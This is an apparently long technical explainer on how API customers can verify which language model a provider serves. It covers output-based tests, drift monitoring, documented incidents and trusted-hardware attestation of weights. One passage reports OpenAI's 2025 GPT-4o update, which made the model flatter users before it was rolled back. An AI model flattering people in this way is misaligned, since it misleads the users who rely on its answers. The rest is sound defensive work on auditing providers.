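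Under the same broad definition of honesty, the MMD and rank tests had zero power to detect 10% substitution. TokenRhythm used its own adaptations of both tests. Its main comparison gave the MMD test two answers per prompt instead of the original ten, but a separate check with ten answers also found zero power. The older tests count any difference as evidence, so they can detect almost nothing when the threshold is set to tolerate every honest configuration.

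### Why the customer can't just rerun the request

Even at temperature 0, an honest provider's answer to a prompt often differs from the reference copy's, so a customer can't rely on the simpler test of checking that the two are identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one input through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, on the same serving software, and got 80 different outputs.

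The cause is the rounding described in the first section. The order of additions depends on how the server groups requests and on which kernel the GPU uses. A kernel here is a small program for GPU arithmetic, unrelated to the similarity kernels above. Different GPU models and software versions use different kernels. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. When one of these is full, the token's route can depend on other customers' text, which adds another source of variation.

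Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that deterministic kernels can remove much of this variation. These kernels give identical results however the server groups its requests, as long as the model, software and type of GPU stay the same. A customer with the same setup could then check whether its results match the provider's exactly. But providers use many kinds of GPU and often write their own kernels, so most customers would not have the same setup.

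Rounding also affects log probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that methods based on log probabilities are "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism" in production. If the reference copy gives a token a log probability of −0.223 and the provider reports −0.226, the customer can't tell from that one difference whether the cause is quantization or a different GPU. To deal with this, Karvonen and colleagues first measure how much results vary between machines running the claimed model, then average over many tokens.

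### Replaying the answer with a shared seed

Their main method, Token-DiFR, gives the reference copy the prompt and the provider's complete answer, then checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's text up to that point. A mismatch at token 40 therefore doesn't affect the comparison at token 41. If the copy had to write the same answer itself, small differences would add up. If each token matched with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would match in full only about 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰).

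Replaying an answer is also often three to five times faster than generating one, because the copy processes all the tokens in parallel.

At temperatures above 0, the checker must also reproduce the provider's random choices. A model gives every candidate token a raw score called a logit. Many serving programs, including the open-source vLLM, then add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. A computer generates these random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the sampling code can generate them again.

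For each candidate token i, the checker computes

zᵢ = logitᵢ + T · gᵢ

where T is the temperature and gᵢ is the Gumbel noise. The token with the highest z is the one that the checker expects. The score for the provider's token is

score = z(expected token) − z(provider's token)

Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are two candidate tokens. Token A has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, for a total of 2.1. Token B has a logit of 1.8 and noise of 0.5, for a total of 2.3. The checker expects B. The score is 0 if the provider returned B and 0.2 if it returned A.

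A is the more likely token, with a probability of 0.55 against 0.45, so a customer without the seed would have no reason to question it. A customer who has the seed can tell that A is wrong, and the score measures by how much. Rounding would have had to change the gap between the two logits by 0.2 to produce A.

One such mismatch proves little, because machines running the correct model occasionally produce different results. To calibrate the test, the checker generates text with the correct model on trusted hardware, replays it on the reference copy and records the scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 from the correct model scored above 0.12. With 4-bit quantization, one token in 100 scored above 1.04. The checker caps extreme scores to limit the effect of outliers, averages the scores over a batch of tokens and sets a threshold that batches from the correct model rarely exceed,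 say 1% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, each on 2,000 prompts. They report in their summary that over 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the checker, but in their detailed results the rate ranged from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on the model and setup. For the 4-bit versions it was 92% or 93%, so a checker needs many tokens to detect the difference. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The "8-bit cache" column refers to quantizing only the stored values from earlier tokens.

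| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

300 tokens, roughly a page of text, are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. The rank test above used up to 3,000 tokens of API output and often missed this quantization. The small temperature change remained hard to detect because the team counted several kinds of GPU setup as honest. When the checker's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

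The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test, which needs no seed, averages the surprisal of the provider's tokens under the reference copy. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.38 for the genuine model and 0.40 for the 4-bit version. A cheating provider could hide this difference by lowering the temperature to 0.89, which brings the 4-bit average down to 0.37. The same change slightly raised the 4-bit version's Token-DiFR score, from 0.05 to 0.06.

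The customer still has to decide which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision on different serving software from Hugging Face, the scores were at least as high as those from quantizing the cache. They left those runs out of their main set of honest runs, and say that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. A customer who counted them as honest could no longer detect 8-bit caches.

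Token-DiFR also requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and use sampling code that the checker can reproduce. At temperature 0, sampling is not random, so customers can already run spot checks without a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at temperature 0. The researchers have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its tokens.

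### Checking the model's internal values

A provider can make the check much faster by sending extra data about the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers the model computes while processing each token. Two versions of a model have slightly different activations even when they choose the same token, so every token provides evidence of which version ran.

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer, with their positions, and send them in compressed form. The checker runs the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. In Activation-DiFR, an alternative by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and checker use a shared random matrix to reduce each list of 4,096 or more activations to a handful of numbers, roughly preserving the distances between lists. The checker then measures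 the distance between the provider's numbers and its own.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It needed about 0.3 bytes of extra data per token to detect an 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B equally well, while TOPLOC needed 0.6. With the harder Qwen model on mismatched GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

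Matching activations show that someone ran the claimed model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, or write it by hand, then run the claimed model over the finished text once and send the activations from that run, which would match perfectly. Neither method can rule this out, because neither checks how the provider chose the tokens.

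Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a forgery would not be worthwhile, since the provider would still have to run the expensive model on every token. But they estimate that processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so a provider that forged activations this way might still save a good deal of money. The researchers recommend using both of their methods for critical applications, so that Token-DiFR checks the sampling.

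### What checks of real providers have found

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared how other companies' versions of the model and its own reference version called tools, such as a search engine or another program. Karvonen and colleagues report that some versions reached only 61% to 72% similarity. Tool calling matters to customers who build agents, but it is a coarse measure, and customers can't tell from a low score whether the cause is quantization, a bug or a badly formatted prompt.

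In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each provider 2,000 prompts at temperature 0, collected about 500,000 tokens and compared each provider's score with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit version and the one with an 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-16-bit model it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its score was close to that of the 8-bit version.

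Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra probably differed because both used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, so their weights may have been exactly as promised. DeepInfra had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests in 2024, while Groq had failed on two of its four models, including this one. The two audits were more than a year apart and used different tests, so both results may be right.

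A mismatch in either Token-DiFR's study or Gao and colleagues' audit is best treated as a reason to ask the provider about its template, precision and default settings. If the mismatch remains after the customer reproduces those settings on its own copy, the case that the provider substituted a different model is much stronger.

A reference copy of an eight-billion-weight Llama can run on one GPU, but the largest open-weight models need a whole server or more, which is often why customers pay a provider to run them. The customer can reduce the cost by checking only a small random sample of answers, because quantizing a model changes all its answers.

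### Closed models

Token-DiFR, API-TAIL and the rank test need the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use them. The MMD test needs only sample answers, so a customer can use it to check a reseller against the developer's own API, but not to check the developer.

The developer could run the more sensitive checks itself. A customer that suspected a cloud company of serving a degraded version could send the developer its prompts, answers and seeds to replay. Developers also have reasons to check their own machines. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks. It had stopped the company's software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

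To check the developer, an auditor would need a random sample of real traffic and access to the weights under conditions the developer accepted. Seeds would matter more here than for open-weight models, because customers can't set the temperature to 0 on models such as GPT-6 Astra. The developer would also need to publish a hash of the weights so that customers knew the auditor had tested the version they were paying for. With zero-knowledge proofs, which a later section covers, the auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights.

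## Can a customer tell whether a model has changed?

A customer can check for changes by storing a model's answers and comparing them with later ones. This requires no copy of the weights, so it works on closed models, and customers can use it to test the developer as well as a reseller. But it can reveal only changes since the first sample, not whether the provider was already serving the wrong model then.

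### What a pinned version promises

A model name can be pinned to one fixed version, called a snapshot, or it can be an alias that the provider switches to a newer version whenever it chooses. Customers can't always tell from the name which kind it is. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is pinned, because Anthropic stopped including dates in model names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's guarantee covers only pinned names.

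OpenAI recommends pinned versions to developers who want consistent behavior, and also tells them to "run evals for your applications", meaning their own tests.

Anthropic said on an older documentation page that models with the same date "do not change". On the current page, it promises that a model's weights and "configuration" stay fixed, but it remains free to change the serving systems around them. It doesn't define "configuration", so it is unclear whether adding a hidden instruction to the customer's prompt would break the promise.

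### A field meant to signal changes

In November 2023, OpenAI began returning a short string called system_fingerprint with some models' answers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) told developers that a change in the string meant OpenAI had altered something on its systems, so their outputs might change too.

Ristea and Mavroudis checked how stable the string was. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, always with the same account, the same seed and a temperature of 0. They collected 11,600 observations per name.

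| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | pinned | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |

OpenAI probably runs the pinned model on many groups of machines, with different software, hardware or settings, and sends each request to one of them. This is a far more likely explanation for the 163 values returned in two months than 163 different sets of weights. Ristea and Mavroudis held everything on the customer's side constant, so the variation must come from OpenAI's side. But they list the loaded weights as one possible source among several, and OpenAI has not documented exactly what the string encodes. The study therefore shows that the serving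 configuration kept changing, but not whether the weights ever changed.

The strings did carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 version and none with the May or November versions, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to the August version. But customers can't rely on this for long, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

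### Comparing a model with its past self

Without such a field, the customer has to keep its own record. It chooses some prompts, sends each one many times, and stores the answers as a baseline, along with the date, the settings and the model name in each response. The baseline should cover several days and times of day so that it includes the normal variation between the provider's machines. The customer then sends the same prompts with the same settings on a schedule and compares the old and new answers with a two-sample test, such as the MMD test from the previous section.

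Cost is the main obstacle to detecting changes. The DailyBench project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs cents per year. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top candidates for that token.

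Rounding makes these numbers vary slightly from request to request, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests, before and after, and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

where n is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ is the average for token i. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in the baseline, and −0.53, −1.14 and −2.87 today. The differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03, so S is 0.04. A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would produce an S that large.

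To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise to them. With ten requests to each version, log-probability tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test and 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $146 with the MMD test and $332 with the algebra questions.

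The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It and the other two tests did much worse on LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The bigger problem is that customers often can't get log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and most of the newest closed models don't.

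### Detecting changes from text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are tied for first place. If Δ is the first token's logit minus the second's, and no other token is close, the model picks the first token with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

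where T is the temperature. Suppose an update moves Δ from 0 to 0.02. At temperature 1, P rises from 0.5 to 0.505, which would take tens of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and a few dozen answers are enough.

The paper proves this for any number of tokens, using a signal-to-noise ratio that measures how easy a small change is to detect. With two tokens and a small change δ in Δ, the square of the ratio is

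P(1 − P) · (δ/T)²

At a tie, P(1 − P) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, P(1 − P) shrinks faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. An ordinary prompt at temperature 0 is therefore almost useless for detecting small changes, because the model gives the same answer before and after them.

Rounding and variations in arithmetic on busy servers make exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should be extremely rare. The team's method, B3IT, finds them by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer as border inputs. It found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The customer has to search again for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for another.

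B3IT then collects 50 baseline answers to each of five border inputs. At every check, it collects three new answers to each input and compares them with the baseline using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the baseline was half "A" and half "B" and the new answers are all "A", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

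An unchanged model would also give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one prompt can't show that the model has changed. The average distance over five such prompts would reach 0.5 only if this happened on all five, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

In tests on altered versions of nine open-weight models, B3IT detected changes with an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks at that accuracy would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The MMD test at temperature 0 had an AUC of 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. When the only change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

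B3IT needs a low temperature and a visible first token. It failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting, so its customers have to compare longer answers instead, a more expensive and less sensitive method.

### False alarms add up

A customer who tests an unchanged model every day at a 5% false positive rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5%, the customer raises the alarm only when the p-value is below 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value that small, so the customer needs at least 7,300. The stricter threshold also makes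 the test miss more small changes.

A customer can reduce false alarms by following up each alarm with a second test on fresh answers. If each test has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on a given day is 0.01%, and the chance of this happening at least once in a year of daily testing is about 3.6%. But both tests use the same baseline, and an unrepresentative baseline will make both fail day after day. This is a good reason to make the baseline much larger than the daily sample.

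These corrections deal only with chance. If a provider moves the model to new hardware, the outputs may actually change slightly, and a sensitive enough test will correctly keep detecting the difference. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly. A 5% false positive rate would have produced over 200 false alarms a day. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

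With that rule, the method loses most of its sensitivity. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, far more than a single fine-tuning step would cause. The rule can also miss a model that the provider phases in over several weeks, because each day's responses would look much like the previous day's.

### What monitoring has found

Even with this strict rule, the team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints in just over four months, or 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and one was on xAI's 14. All but three affected open-weight models, which made up most of the sample. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

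In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One had a documented cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, on January 29 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. A customer who relied on the model name would not have known this without reading the changelog.

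### Four cases

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure drift, and compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues object that this method takes thousands of queries and that the models compared were "explicitly not the same version". The study showed that behavior can shift between releases, which is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it is not evidence that OpenAI changed a model while keeping the same pinned version name.

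In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app without changing the model's name. It had already made five major updates to the model there in about a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A monitor that ran throughout could have recorded three changes in under a week. The release and the rollback changed the weights, while the Sunday change only added a new instruction, but all three would have appeared to the monitor as changes in the model's output.

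OpenAI's own tests had mostly missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A customer's monitor can also miss a change if its prompts don't test the behavior that changed.

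In August 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. The first, on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the share at about 0.8% initially. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then greatly increased that share, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on August 31. The second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

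Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first of three bugs from August 5 to September 4. The company's evaluations were not sensitive enough to catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms.

A customer would also have struggled to detect the problem. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a customer who sends 15 test requests a day has only an 11% chance each day that at least one will be misrouted. If 16% go to the wrong server, the chance is 93%, but one or two odd answers out of 15 may not be enough to trigger an alarm. The second and third bugs were in the software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, so they could have occurred without any change to the weights.

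In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, again complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it changed the system prompt to tell the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from this change.

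Anthropic says that its API was not affected. If so, a customer monitoring the API would have correctly found no change, even as colleagues using Claude Code correctly noticed that something had got worse. Any monitor that sends single prompts would have missed the idle-session bug, which appeared only in long conversations resumed after a break.

### Finding the cause

Log-probability tracking and B3IT can detect that a model's outputs have changed, but not why. The cause could be new weights, quantization, a new system prompt, different hardware or a routing error.

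The way a model's output changes sometimes helps narrow down the cause. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked in 2025, the tokens in the reply changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the provider had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and not to the model.

Customers can also run the same prompts through another host. In August 2025, the routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, and the other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms. A customer who saw problems on Anthropic's API but not on Amazon's would have had reason to suspect the serving systems before the weights. For an open-weight model, the customer can also replay the answers on a reference copy with different settings until one matches.

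A customer of a closed model can usually do no more than send the provider the dates, prompts and answers and ask for an explanation. A well-documented change justifies asking, and retesting any product built on the model, but it is not enough evidence to accuse the provider of breaking a promise about weights.

### When the test finds nothing

A long run of tests without an alarm doesn't rule out a change that affects a small share of traffic. Suppose a customer draws 300 prompts at random from its own traffic and finds no change on any of them. Even if the test catches every change on the prompts it covers, an update could still affect 1% of the traffic, because a random sample of 300 would include none of the affected prompts about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

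A provider can recognize monitoring requests, just as it can fingerprinting tests. Chauvin and colleagues add that it could store the old log probabilities and return those. Longer and more varied prompts are harder to recognize, but using them removes much of the cost advantage that makes frequent monitoring practical.

Even if the provider is honest, two different sets of weights can give indistinguishable answers to every prompt the customer tries. For example, a few steps of LoRA training break a promise to keep the weights fixed, but may have no effect that a customer could measure.

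## What does attestation by trusted hardware prove?

Attestation can tie the hash of a weights file to the machine that uses the file, so it can reveal a change in the weights that no test of the model's answers would catch. The customer's own software checks the hardware's signed statement before sending a prompt.

A valid attestation proves that the prompt is going to a genuine chip running a particular program. It identifies the model only if the provider has included the weights in what the machine measures. Most products now on the market are instead sold with the promise that the provider can't read its customers' prompts.

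### Protected memory

Companies routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it. The operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can then read it in memory, according to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that closes this gap. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* gives an industry definition under which a TEE also prevents outsiders from adding, removing or altering data while the TEE is using it. This integrity protection matters more than secrecy to a customer who wants to know which model is answering, because a provider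 that could write to the memory could load the right weights and then overwrite them.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others), so a provider can run ordinary serving software inside it.

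### From startup to the first prompt

Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs its models on machines dedicated to one customer. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the attestation checks for both AMD and Intel processors. On AMD, the customer's side does nearly all the checking.

As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software it loads, which means computing a hash of it. A common way to combine the measurements is a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

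new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register starts at a known value and is updated with the firmware, then the operating system's kernel, then the serving program. Its final value depends on all three and on their order. If the provider changes one line of the serving program, the final value changes, and in practice nothing loaded afterwards can restore the old value.

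The customer runs a small program, which Cohere calls a proxy, on its own machines. The proxy sends the server a random number called a nonce. The server replies with a signed report that contains the measurements and is tied to that nonce. Without the nonce, the provider could save a report, change the software and keep sending the old report.

The proxy then checks the signature against AMD's certificates. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the individual chip's key. A valid chain shows that a real AMD processor produced the report, not a program imitating one. It doesn't show whether the processor is running the right software, so the proxy also compares the measurements with a list of approved values that Cohere publishes.

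It matters who can change that list. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app from the company sol pbc that makes similar checks before it sends any text to a cloud model. The accepted values are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change them without visibly shipping everyone a new release. The app also refuses any processor whose firmware is below a minimum version, and it sends nothing if a check fails.

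The last step ties the connection to the machine. A dishonest host sitting between the customer and a genuine TEE could forward the nonce, pass back the genuine report, and then ask the customer to encrypt the prompt with the host's own key. To prevent this, the TEE generates a key pair in its protected memory and puts the public key in the signed report. The proxy encrypts the prompt with that key, and only the TEE holds the private key that decrypts it. Google Cloud offers developers a software kit that does much the same for an ordinary encrypted web connection.

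On Intel processors, an outside service run by Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. The customer therefore has to trust Intel's service too, but the token can help in a dispute because, according to Cohere's documentation, an auditor or a court can verify Intel's signature later. On AMD processors, a temporary key inside the customer's own proxy signs the record of the check, so nobody else has reason to trust that record.

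### Adding the GPU

Most of a language model's computation runs on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory. If the attestation covered only the CPU, the host could attach a GPU with debugging enabled and read the prompts there.

Recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs can produce their own attestation evidence. In Cohere's system, this evidence shows that the GPU is genuine, that it started with debugging disabled, that its confidential-computing mode is active, and which firmware and driver it runs. The proxy sends the evidence to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with reference values signed by NVIDIA. The processor's TEE and the GPU also set up an authenticated, encrypted link, so the host can't read what passes between them. The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and driver, but not the model weights in its memory.

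*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes an alternative for accelerators that lack these features. The provider attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE so that nothing else on the machine can reach it. Data then crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper calls the approach "not airtight". It also excludes the links between accelerators from its scope, although the largest models run on many accelerators at once.

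Protecting the GPU adds relatively little work. The GPU decrypts data on arrival and calculates with unencrypted numbers in its private memory, so much of the extra work is encrypting data that crosses the link between the CPU and GPU. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, is only 40 kilobytes. The 140 gigabytes of a large model's weights cross once, when the model loads. A server that keeps moving weights or cached values between CPU and GPU memory would have more data to encrypt.

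Cai and colleagues evaluated TEEs as a remedy for model substitution and found a modest overhead that appeared manageable, especially when the server handled many requests at once. Cohere charges Model Vault customers nothing extra for the encrypted version, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), although a launch price doesn't measure the overhead. A zero-knowledge proof could identify the model without trusted hardware, but MIRI estimates that it would be slower by several orders of magnitude. At a factor of 1,000, an answer that now takes one second would take about 17 minutes.

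### From the program to the weights

A model server is a general-purpose program that runs whatever weights file it loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design requires the program inside the TEE to be "agnostic to the model architecture and weights", so the same program can serve many models. A provider could load Llama 3.1 70B on one machine and Llama 3.1 8B on another. Both machines would report the same program measurement, so a customer who paid for the larger model would see every check pass on either one.

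Cai and colleagues therefore require verifiable measurements of the weights as well as the serving software. One way to include the weights is to put their expected hash in a settings file that the hardware measures, and have the server hash the weights at startup and stop if they don't match. A3S's *TEE & Privacy* documents a server that works roughly this way. It checks the SHA-256 hash of every model file and won't start if one is wrong. But the operator has to turn the check on and supply the hashes. Unless the attestation covers those settings, the operator could change both the weights and the expected hash without the customer noticing.

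Alternatively, the server can hash the weights it loads and add the hash to the signed report. One measured program can then serve many models, and the customer can tell from the report which one it has loaded.

A check at startup doesn't cover later changes to the model. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a feature that lets SGLang, a widely used serving program, update a model's weights when the running server receives a request. The measured configuration has to block such a feature, or the server has to repeat the check after every update.

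The file's hash also doesn't show how the server uses the file. Some serving programs can quantize weights as they load them, so the hash could match the published 16-bit weights while the customer's answers came from a 4-bit version. The measured configuration therefore has to include the precision, as well as the system prompt and sampling settings if the provider has made promises about them.

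The program must also answer with the model it loaded. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a service that uses a TEE to sign a hash of each request, its output and the time, so that a customer can prove the output came from that TEE. The service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These developers don't share the weights of their closed models, so the TEE presumably sends requests for those models to the developer's API. In that case, the signature shows that the answer came through an attested program, but the customer must still trust the developer about which model produced it.

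Preventing theft of the weights gives model owners their own reason to connect them with attested code. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the provider stores the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the key only to a machine whose attestation matches an approved program. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement. The key server checks the attestation for the model owner, and the customer need not see the result.

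The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a proposed standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a single document that identifies a model's weights, lists measurements of the software allowed to unlock them, and carries signatures from the model's builder and the custodian of the key. In a demonstration, the key server released a key to an approved program and refused one to a changed program. The demonstration used synthetic attestations and a placeholder key and loaded no weights, so it tested the rules for releasing keys but not the hardware. The standard is mainly meant to protect weights on a customer's machines, but a provider that showed customers the manifest, and proof that its servers enforced it, would also tell them which weights it used.

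### Open-weight and closed models

If the attestation does include the weights' hash and the model is open-weight, the customer can download the published weights, hash them and compare the two values. This check needs disk space but no GPU. At half a gigabyte per second, hashing 140 gigabytes takes less than five minutes.

Comparing hashes of the weights is far more sensitive than any test on outputs. It would detect a change to a single weight, and rounding can't cause false positives. But it can also be stricter than a customer may want. The hash changes if a provider converts the weights to another file format, even if every number stays the same, or if it openly sells an 8-bit version. In either case, the provider can publish its conversion program so that customers can convert the original weights and hash the result themselves.

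Nobody outside the provider has a closed model's weights, so customers can't compute the hash themselves, but they can compare attested hashes over time. If the hash is the same in January and in June, the customer knows that the machines it reached used the same weights both times. That is good evidence for a claim that a model hasn't changed, such as Anthropic's promise not to update the weights behind a model ID, and much better evidence than a series of tests that found no change.

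Attestation does little to support a provider's claim about which model it is serving. A developer that sold a small model under a large model's name from the start would show the same hash every day. A change in the hash also doesn't show how much the weights changed.

An outside evaluator could make a closed model's hash more informative by testing the model on an attested machine and publishing the hash with the results. A customer who later saw the same hash would know that they were using the weights the evaluator tested. Hashes could also help check a claim that a model is identical on two cloud platforms. Matching hashes would show that the weights are the same, but a mismatch would not prove that the models differ, because platforms with different chips may store the same model in different formats.

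### Published code, reproducible builds and public logs

A program's measurement is a hash of its compiled form, which people can't easily read. To learn what the program does, the customer has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with that hash. Ordinary build tools often produce a slightly different file each time, for instance because they record the date or fetch a newer version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who builds the program from the same source gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash.

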